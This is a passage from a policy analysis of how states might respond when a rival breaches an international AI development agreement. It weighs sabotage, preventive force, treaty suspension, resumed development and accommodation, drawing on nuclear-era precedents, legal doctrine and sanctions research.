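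Even the delay to training is uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that State B could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it across several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. Their argument is stronger as long as training needs enormous sites, but site size matters much less once the model exists, because one copy fits on 16 chips.

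RAND researchers have raised a different objection. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of attack can still slow the project down and steer it away from the most alarming methods. Neither effect helps State A much once State B has trained the system.

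The objection becomes stronger after training, because State B can expect to keep some of the system's value even if it is attacked. Suppose again that the system is worth 100 to State B, and that hidden copies would preserve 30 of that after an attack. Let D be the value of everything else the attack would destroy, such as data centres that also serve banks and hospitals. If State B gives up the system, it loses 100. If it refuses and the attack is certain, it loses 70 + D, so the threat works only if D is more than 30. If State B thinks an attack is 50 per cent likely, D has to be more than 130. State A would therefore be tempted to threaten ordinary infrastructure, which conflicts with Article XII's rules on proportion and harm to civilians.

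State A could also steal the system's weights, which is still possible after training. A commenter on the Wildeford and Delaney essay defends MAIM by suggesting that such theft is itself a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Copying makes State B's system almost impossible to eliminate, but State A would need to steal only one copy. Theft would do little for a government that fears the system itself, since two countries would then have it.

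### Attacking the owner of a capable system

The finished system may also make State B harder to attack. It might find weaknesses in State B's networks before State A can exploit them, help detect preparations for a strike, or assist in a counterattack. Mazarr argues that a country that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could block the attack altogether. If he is right, MAIM gives a state that fears sabotage a reason to finish quickly. This danger is much smaller for a modest breach, and even a very capable system would need time to affect factories, missiles and air defences.

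Nuclear weapons limit both sides. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that governments can disconnect the systems that control their nuclear forces from outside networks, so even a state with superintelligence might struggle to disarm a rival. If so, State A could survive State B's lead without attacking, which weakens the case for risking an attack. State B may also have nuclear weapons and might use them if attacked. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to some cyberattacks, and a missile strike on a data centre would presumably be more provocative than a cyberattack. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

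Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better AI-driven monitoring could make it increasingly difficult. Rivals that could no longer sabotage projects covertly would have only missile threats left. Defenders of MAIM would respond by deliberately keeping projects vulnerable. Delaney mentions building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity. Weaker security is risky once prohibited systems exist, because it also makes it easier for criminals or a third country to steal the weights.

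Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that such threats would succeed, assuming that the United States leads in AI. He reaches this figure by multiplying a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out enough sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These are his personal judgments about a project still under way. The chance of removing a finished system would presumably be lower.

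State A's uncertainty about what the system can do may deter it from attacking. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that the system gives State B decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that State B would use that power against it, and a 40 per cent chance that an attack would prevent this. The attack would then have a 6 per cent chance of averting disaster. It makes sense only if State A thinks the disaster would be nearly 17 times as bad as the consequences of attacking. If State B can convince State A that it is half as likely to be hostile, the disaster would have to be about 33 times as bad.

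*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Fully reassuring them would be very difficult if they were certain that AI would bring decisive power and that the United States wanted to use it against them. Rivals are unlikely to be certain of either, so moderate reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. They may also need to trust the United States only until they catch up.

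Patell and Guest explain that a public promise is more believable from a government with a reputation for restraint. State B has just broken an agreement, so it would find it harder to make a believable promise than the United States would in their paper. They also note that a promise a country would suffer for breaking today might seem trivial if that country became far more powerful, and that later leaders may have different aims.

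State B also has to decide how much to reveal. If it shows that the system is powerful, it may discourage an attack, but it also confirms the danger. If it says the system is weak, State A may suspect a trick, or believe the claim and decide that an attack is safe. American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had left doubts about whether Iraq had banned weapons before 2003, partly to deter Iran. Those doubts helped the United States justify its invasion.

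### Osirak and other attacks on nuclear programmes

States' past attacks on one another's nuclear programmes provide some evidence about using sabotage and force against AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea as precedents for sabotaging AI projects. The most disputed case is Israel's air strike of June 7, 1981, which destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Israel chose that moment partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city.

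Supporters of the strike argue that it kept Saddam from having a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait nine years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a more mixed conclusion in 2011, using Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 war. In her account, Iraq had been exploring the option of a bomb without a firm commitment to build one, and the strike made it more determined. Saddam then started a secret weapons programme. It had to use uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult route than the one a reactor might have offered, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

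Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor, and other governments have reacted differently. Syria, for example, did not rebuild the secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Finding all the targets is a more consistent problem. American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq's programme ended largely because inspectors could search the country after its defeat, and State A could not expect similar access to a major power.

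In 2010, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a study of when states attack nuclear programmes, using cases from the 1940s to 2000 and including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. If this carries over to AI, State A's decision may depend as much on its history with State B as on the size of the breach.

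Their data cover countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so they offer little guidance on attacking AI systems that have already been trained. China's history suggests that governments become more cautious about attacking once a country has the weapon. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964. In 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked. China could retaliate with even a few bombs, but a prohibited AI system may or may not give State B a way to retaliate.

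### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran show that a successful strike can leave much unresolved, including how long it has delayed the target's program. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. A preliminary American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, suggested a delay of a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several important facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years.

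*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that on the day the bombing began Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this figure is historical, and that the agency's failure to verify the uranium's use does not prove that Iran has diverted it to weapons.

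The bombing also prevented an inspection. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

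Another war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant that month but could not enter the bombed sites. In November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, proposed that inspectors return gradually. Murphy reports that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections.

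Enrichment plants resemble data centres in this comparison, and the uranium resembles the weights. The attackers could hit large buildings, but 17 months later inspectors still could not account for uranium that Iran can move in small containers. State A would be in a worse position because State B could copy its weights and run them on any suitable chips, whereas Iran cannot copy its uranium and would need working plants to enrich it further. An attack would also probably end inspections, which would be State A's best source of information about what had survived. State A might therefore do better to get inspectors into State B before deciding whether to attack.

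Iran had not built a bomb, and it could not threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation. The strikes are therefore better evidence about what bombing can destroy than about how a stronger country with a finished AI system would respond.

### The law on preventive force

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states but preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on this right and on what it calls "longstanding precedent". Training a model is not an armed attack, so State A's legal case depends on whether it may act before one occurs.

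Some governments and lawyers hold that a state may not use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Others, including Britain and the United States, accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite the *Caroline* affair, in which British forces destroyed a rebel supply ship in American waters in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A panel that advised the UN secretary-general in 2004 accepted this right but said that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, where State B may have a veto.

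The broadest position would allow preventive force against threats that are not imminent. The United States claimed this right in its 2002 security strategy, and most states reject it. A more moderate argument relies on a broader meaning of "imminent". In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, proposed that a state should also consider whether it will have another chance to prevent an attack. State A could use this argument shortly before training ends. It would still need evidence that State B was planning an attack, since having a powerful weapon does not establish that.

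Reactions to past strikes have depended heavily on politics. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak as a violation of the Charter, with the United States voting in favour. In 2025 the United States told the Council that its own strikes on Iran were collective self-defence with Israel. The Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn them.

International law gives State A more freedom to respond without force. A state can answer a breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as they are proportionate, involve no force and aim to restore compliance. They should also be reversible where possible. Temporarily disrupting State B's access to computing services might qualify, but a cyber operation that physically destroyed its chips would probably count as force.

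Article XII would help State A most if it attacked another member, which arguably consented in advance. But the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can waive its protection from future attacks. A country that never joined has not consented, so State A would have to justify attacking it under the ordinary law of self-defence.

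## Resuming development or accepting the new system

State A has a stronger legal case for setting aside its own obligations than for attacking State B. It can respond in kind by resuming the development it gave up, or it can accept that State B has the system and bargain over how State B uses it.

### Suspension for breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out what the other parties may do when one party breaks a treaty. The breach must be "material", meaning that the party has repudiated the treaty without justification or violated a provision essential to its purpose. A late report on chip stocks would not be a material breach, but a training run even 10 per cent above the compute limit probably would be, because the definition depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation.

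If State A and State B were the only parties, State A could suspend all or part of the agreement, or end it. With more members, there are three routes. The other members can unanimously suspend or end the agreement. A member that the breach specially affects can suspend it in its dealings with State B alone. Any innocent member can suspend its own obligations towards everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position. State A needs the third route, because if it resumes training, it stops keeping to the limit towards every member, not only State B. The UN lawyers who drafted the article gave disarmament treaties as their example of where this route would apply.

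Suspension keeps more of the agreement in place for the parties to return to than termination does. State A could suspend the training limit and still admit inspectors and declare its chips. However, State A has to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections, which would use up a quarter to a half of a response window of six to twelve months. The Convention allows a shorter wait in cases of "special urgency" but does not define the term.

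State A also cannot act on a forecast that State B will break the agreement. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had ended a treaty on Danube dams too early, because when Hungary gave notice in May 1992, Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river but had not yet done so. The same objection would apply if State A acted while State B was still assembling chips, but not once State B's training run had passed the limit.

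MIRI's draft treaty does not provide for in-kind responses. If its Executive Council finds a violation, the listed remedies are more monitoring, giving up chips, sanctions and a recommendation to use force, none of which frees the other members to train. A member may leave over "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. State A could therefore leave lawfully, but it would no longer have the large clusters it needs to catch up. This fits the aim of Scher and colleagues, who want nobody to build superintelligence, regardless of who moved first. But they do not say in the draft whether Article 60 still applies, which a government planning its response would want to know.

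Article 60 does not apply if the system belongs to a country outside the agreement, because that country has not breached it. Finke suggests that Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, might apply if a non-member gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, so members may be unable to use it if their agreement plans for such outsiders. An ordinary withdrawal clause is safer. Finke recommends four months' notice, which would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that researchers have compared.

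### What decides whether State A can catch up

Permission to resume does little for State A if it is not ready to do so. In 1961, for example, the Soviet Union ended an informal moratorium on nuclear tests that it and the United States had observed since 1958. It announced on August 30 that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb two days later. The United States tested underground within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, partly because its preparations had lapsed and partly because President Kennedy hesitated. By then the Soviet Union had completed a long series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. When the Senate considered a partial test ban in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the condition that the United States keep its weapons laboratories staffed and stay ready to resume testing promptly.

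Computing power may be the easiest part of resuming development for State A. The 10^25 FLOP run that took 10,000 H100s four weeks would take 100,000 of them less than three days. If State A has kept large data centres for permitted work, it can switch them to training, though its hospitals and companies may lose services they rely on. Chips it has surrendered or scattered among small sites are much less useful.

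The parties could let each other keep a reserve of chips, but its size would be contentious. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, leaves some chips in "cold storage", beyond the rival's reach. According to Forethought, these reserves are split according to countries' shares of chips before the deal, with 80 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent in China. If both sides destroyed all their other chips, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. The reserves would therefore help the United States respond to a breach by the other side far more than they would help China.

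Researchers are harder to keep in reserve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. After several years of a halt, many would have changed careers and forgotten the practical details that are never published. The draft treaty proposes to monitor where former AI researchers work, and cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. State A could similarly employ its researchers on AI safety, which would keep the teams together, but State B might reasonably see those teams as preparation for a breakout.

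State A may also have to unlock its own chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with an added processor that can prove what the chip has done and block work that the agreed rules forbid. If two blocs do not trust each other, each could supply its own version of this processor, and the device would lock if the two outputs did not match. This protects both blocs against hidden flaws, but State A might then be unable to lift the restrictions on its own chips without State B's cooperation. State B, meanwhile, could have trained its system on undeclared chips with no such processor. To keep State B from blocking the unlocking, the parties could agree that compliant parties' chips will be unlocked if inspectors find a material breach, and they could test the process before anyone needs it.

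In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in restarting ends the agreement at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, so a month spent unlocking chips shortens the agreement by about four months.

Once State B has finished its system, State A starts from behind. If State A finds out after one month and needs five more to build an equal system, State B will have had its own for six months by then. State B is six months ahead if research has continued at the usual pace, and a year ahead if the system has doubled that pace. State A might still recover if it is much stronger than State B. In Gan's model, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, and a follower that has moved in front has nobody to learn from. But if State B is the stronger country, State A may never close the gap by resuming development alone, and would also have to slow State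 B down by cutting off its chips.

### The danger of a restarted race

Resuming development may recreate the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent, possibly in a worse form. Forethought warns that Plan A lets countries build up chips, with the world's stock growing about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the deal, and what would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress could take less than a day. Companies would also have published techniques that regulators judged too dangerous to use, and a government leaving the deal could apply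 all of them at once.

Gan's model gives a more hopeful picture because it treats speed differently. In it, danger comes from having a capable AI system in use and from each step up in capability, and safety research reduces both. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If both countries pause for a year before going ahead, the risk of catastrophe is 27 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if they race from the start. Faster progress adds danger in the model only by leaving less time for safety research. Forethought thinks that speed itself is dangerous, which seems right if people need time to notice and correct mistakes.

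Even the hopeful result, in which a two-year pause cuts the risk to 7 per cent, depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's project. If both projects instead run to completion, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent, so the pause makes almost no difference. State A should therefore expect little safety from winning the race unless it can also stop State B's project.

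A failed pause can also use up both a country's lead and the public's willingness to try again, according to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay still says that a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

State A could limit the damage by announcing a limit on the training it resumes. In May 1986 President Reagan, responding to a range of Soviet violations, stopped observing the limits of an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He also promised that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union, as Koch and colleagues recount. State A could resume training with no more computing power than State B used, and offer to stop again if State B did. State A might not match State B's system, because equal computing power would not give it State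 B's methods. But the limit would give other members less reason to start their own projects.

### The radar that came down

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to stop either superpower from defending its whole territory against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east. Former Soviet officials later said their government had chosen the site to avoid building on permafrost farther north.

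Koch and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union backed down over the radar. Soviet delegates first claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1985 they suggested stopping work if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to remove the equipment if the United States promised not to leave the treaty, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States rejected every offer and insisted that only the foundations of the two main buildings could remain. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister called the radar a "clear violation" of the treaty.

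The United States pressed the Soviet Union mostly by withholding future agreements, and it did so unevenly. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past commitments an essential prerequisite for new ones. Nine months later he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing. In August 1988 the United States said it could conclude no agreement on long-range nuclear weapons or space defences while the radar existed. By 1990, after the Soviets had promised to dismantle the radar, the United States was willing to sign the long-range weapons agreement if dismantling had made reasonable progress. The two presidents signed it in 1991, while the demolition was still under way.

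Reagan never devised a penalty specifically for the radar, and the United States did not leave the treaty over it. Washington had leverage because Gorbachev wanted what it was withholding. He was trying to improve relations with the West and cut military spending.

### The missile that stayed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. By 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile. That December the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies involved and began research on a missile of its own. The treaty allowed this research as long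 as nobody flight-tested the missile.

On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, citing Russia's material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and it kept the missile in dispute. The treaty ended on August 2. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later, but took several more years to give such weapons to army units.

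Analysts had disagreed from the start about the right response. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, wanted to deny Russia any benefit. He proposed that the United States warn Russia that, unless it corrected the violation within about six months, the United States would test, in an eastern European country, airships with radar for tracking cruise missiles. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States could keep the airships there and add more interceptors. Acton opposed leaving the treaty because the United States already had similar missiles at sea and on aircraft, while Russia had complained for a decade that the treaty kept it from weapons it needed, so leaving would have given Moscow what it wanted. He also opposed retaliating against New START, the treaty on long-range weapons, because the United States learned more about Russian forces from its inspections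 than Russia could learn about American ones.

Denial depended on equipment that failed. In October 2015 one of the airships broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, dragging a cable that cut power lines, and the programme never recovered.

Thomas Moore, a former Republican adviser on arms control in the Senate, took a harder line in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*. He argued that Reagan had won the 1987 treaty by deploying new missiles in Europe before negotiating, after which the Soviet Union gave up four deployed warheads for each American one. Moore agreed that cancelling the treaty "at present" would help only the country with the banned weapon, but he thought this could change. He also rejected Krasnoyarsk as a model, because Moscow probably wanted the missile-defence treaty more than Washington did, and it was unclear whether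 Moscow wanted the INF Treaty at all.

The Trump administration eventually chose to leave the treaty. It argued that by then the treaty bound only the United States, while Russia ignored it and China, which had never joined, had built a large force of such missiles.

Moore's point about what Moscow wanted explains much of the difference between the two cases. The Soviet Union could gain something from the United States by demolishing an unfinished radar, and the demolition was visible by satellite. Russia had a finished missile that was mobile and resembled permitted ones. It had also long disliked the treaty and, after it seized Crimea in 2014, had poor prospects of better relations. A prohibited AI system is closer to the missile than to the radar on nearly all of these points, so State A should not expect to get rid of it through patience alone.

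Acton's advice applies only in part. State A could deny State B some of the benefit of its prohibited system by fixing weaknesses in its own networks and restricting State B's chips. But the United States could stay in the INF Treaty without losing much because it had other missiles that did the same job. State A has no lawful substitute for a prohibited AI system, so it would lose more by remaining bound. Moore's approach of building first and trading later would be harder to verify for AI than it was for missiles, because inspectors could count destroyed missiles but could not confirm that both sides had deleted every copy of their weights. State A and State B would have to trade limits on chips and inference instead.

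### The steps of accommodation

If State A cannot remove the system and does not want a race, it may accept the system under certain conditions. A workable bargain would have roughly five steps, with State A conceding more as it learned more.

State B would begin by acknowledging the system and declaring how it trained the model, where the weights are and who has had access to them. State A would stop demanding deletion. State B has a reason to be honest only if its declaration will not be used as evidence for further punishment, so State A would have to say in advance which penalties it was giving up.

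State B could agree to run the system only at named data centres and on a fixed number of chips, and not to use it for AI research. It could also promise not to train a successor. State A should care most about this last promise, because inspectors are much more likely to notice a large training run than to notice researchers using the existing system.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, check the chip logs and meter the system's use. They would be unable to find hidden copies, so State A would accept some risk that the system was larger or more heavily used than declared.

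After that, State A might help State B secure the system, since thieves or a third country could otherwise steal the weights and have the system too. State A could share methods for vetting staff, splitting encryption keys and limiting a data centre's outgoing connections without sharing anything that would make the model more capable. But defences that keep out criminals would also keep out State A's own spies and saboteurs, so it should offer this help only if it has largely given up on sabotage.

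State A would restore benefits last and in stages, with banking and ordinary trade before chips. Each benefit should be easy to withdraw. If State A restored everything at the beginning, it would have nothing left to offer for the later steps.

### India's nuclear deal

The closest precedent for such a bargain is the American nuclear agreement with India. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons did not violate the treaty, but its 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules eventually cut India off from most nuclear trade. American sanctions after India's 1998 tests increased this isolation but did not reverse the weapons programme.

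In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a compromise. Their statement called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", which acknowledged its nuclear weapons without formally accepting it as a nuclear-weapon state. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to international inspectors, continue its moratorium on tests and control its nuclear exports. Under the plan that followed in 2006, it opened 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still being built, to inspection.

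The United States changed its law, persuaded the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India, and signed a trade agreement in October 2008. India could now buy foreign uranium and reactors. Under the American law, cooperation would end if India tested again.

The sequence was sensible because India agreed to inspections before trade began, and the threat to stop trade gave it a reason to keep its moratorium. But the deal did not cap India's weapons. Eight reactors stayed outside inspection, India could keep producing bomb material, and critics pointed out that imported fuel for power stations would free more of its own uranium for weapons. India's arsenal has kept growing. An AI deal on the same pattern would put State B's commercial models under inspection but leave the prohibited system in a military laboratory where inspectors could not check it.

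### Israel and Pakistan

The United States accepted less information about Israel's nuclear program in return for Israel's silence about it. During the 1960s, American scientists visited the reactor at Dimona, where Israel made its bomb material, about once a year on tours that Israel controlled. In September 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding whose terms neither government has published. According to historians' reconstruction from later documents, Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American visits to Dimona ended after the understanding was reached.

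That arrangement suited both governments because a secret weapon that nobody uses causes fewer diplomatic problems than a declared one. It would work badly for AI because State B could run its system every day without announcing anything, and State A would have given up its chance to see what the system was doing.

The United States tolerated Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme while it needed Pakistan to help supply the Afghan resistance after the Soviet invasion of 1979. In 1981 it offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years and waived sanctions over the programme. From 1985 a law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and George H. W. Bush declined to certify it again, so most aid stopped. Pakistan had kept enriching uranium throughout, despite giving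 assurances of restraint.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States began helping Pakistan guard the nuclear weapons it had failed to stop Pakistan from building. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on this help, which included helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. Pakistan would not show the Americans where the weapons were, so they could not fully check how it used the help. American officials also debated whether to share the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. They decided against it, partly because of legal doubts about assisting another country's weapons programme. State A's lawyers would face a similar question if an AI agreement banned members from assisting prohibited projects, so the agreement should exempt help with security.

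### Reward or supervision

The main objection to accommodation is that it rewards the violation. State B broke the agreement, kept the system and regained its trade, while the countries that complied have neither the system nor any reward for complying. The usual reply is that isolating State B does not remove the system and leaves it unmonitored.

Pakistan's record supports each side in part. A. Q. Khan, who led its enrichment programme, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The dealings with Iran began around 1987, when the United States was giving Pakistan aid and overlooking the programme, and the sales to Libya began about ten years later, after the aid had stopped. Neither friendship nor isolation prevented the trade, because nobody outside Pakistan supervised the technology in either period. The inspections and security that State A obtains seem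 to matter more than how friendly its relations with State B are.

India's case gives the reply more support, though not as much as it first appears to. Inspectors gained access to civilian plants that had been closed to them, but not to the weapons, which were the reason for India's isolation.

State A can also adjust the reward. If the system would be worth 100 to State B without restrictions, limits on use and research might reduce that to 40. If State A also withheld trade benefits worth 50 over several years, State B would end up 10 worse off than if it had complied. State B will accept this bargain only if it is better than continued isolation. That is possible when isolation would harm State B more than losing the value it gives up by accepting limits, but not when the sanctions barely affect it.

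In an illustration with invented numbers, an isolated State B has a 10 per cent chance each year of having the weights stolen, or about 41 per cent over five years. If acceptance brought inspections and security help that cut the yearly chance to 4 per cent, the five-year chance would fall to about 18 per cent, a drop of roughly 22 percentage points. State A has to weigh that benefit against the chance that its leniency tempts another government to build a prohibited system. If a further violation would be about as bad as a theft, acceptance is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of one by less than 22 percentage points.

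The objection is probably stronger here than in the three nuclear cases. India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the United States could tell the treaty's members that it was making exceptions for outsiders. But State B signed an agreement and broke it, so any concession to it will look like a change in the terms for everyone.

### OpenAI's own threshold

AI developers have faced a small version of this choice under their own rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing it further if that risk was still critical. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI graded abilities instead and committed to halting further development of a model that reached the Critical level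 until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also reserved the right, in effect, to respond in kind by relaxing its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have access to the full functions.

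The 2023 rules might have allowed this release, because they called for judging a model with its safeguards in place, and refusing dangerous requests is a safeguard. The 2025 rules required a halt only until OpenAI had set a suitable standard, so they did not permanently forbid releasing a Critical model either. OpenAI decided for itself what that standard was and whether Astra's controls met it, 27 days after first saying the model might be at the Critical level.

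OpenAI acknowledged the dangerous ability, restricted its use and widened access in stages, much as State B might under an accommodation. But OpenAI had no foreign government to satisfy and stood to earn money from the release. Its conduct is some evidence that a developer will look for ways to keep a valuable system that has exceeded a limit, even one the developer set itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether another party could hold State B to the restrictions afterwards.

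## How enforcement affects later conduct

State A's response to the breach can affect whether State B gives up the system, whether it breaks the agreement again, and how willing other countries are to build prohibited systems after seeing what happens to a violator. A response that succeeds in one respect may not succeed in the others. For example, sanctions that do not change State B's conduct might still deter a third country. Most research measures only one of these effects.

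### Why nuclear sanctions look worse than they are

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller concludes that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting them. He draws on a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

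American laws of 1976 and 1977 cut off aid to many countries that traded in the technology for making bomb material, which gave governments better reason to expect punishment. In his 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller argues that this threat should matter most to countries that relied heavily on the United States. He measures reliance by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. Using statistical models to compare the periods before and after the laws, he finds that countries relying heavily on the United States became less likely to seek a bomb once the threat was credible. Four scholars review the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

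Simple counts support the same conclusion. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq, neither of which relied much on the United States, began one after that. By the count in Miller's book, sanctions on programmes that had already started succeeded in only three of 22 cases.

That success rate is low partly because the governments most afraid of sanctions hold back, as Iklé's view of cautious violators implies. For example, if 20 governments want a bomb and 15 never start because sanctions would ruin them, only the other five face sanctions. If sanctions then stop one of those five, the success rate of imposed sanctions is one in five, even though the policy has prevented or stopped 16 of the 20 programmes.

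Sanctions can still work once imposed if the target misjudged them beforehand. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before the laws made punishment likely, and both backed down. Iraq and, for a time, Iran did so after facing sanctions from many countries instead of the American ones they had expected. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller similarly concludes from Taiwan and Pakistan that a threat can halt a running programme if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions, though Pakistan eventually built a bomb. Jacob (2023) studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and also found that sanctions sometimes helped to end a programme, by limiting its resources or changing the government's motives. Because all four countries restrained their programmes to some degree, the study is evidence of how sanctions help, but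 not of how often they do.

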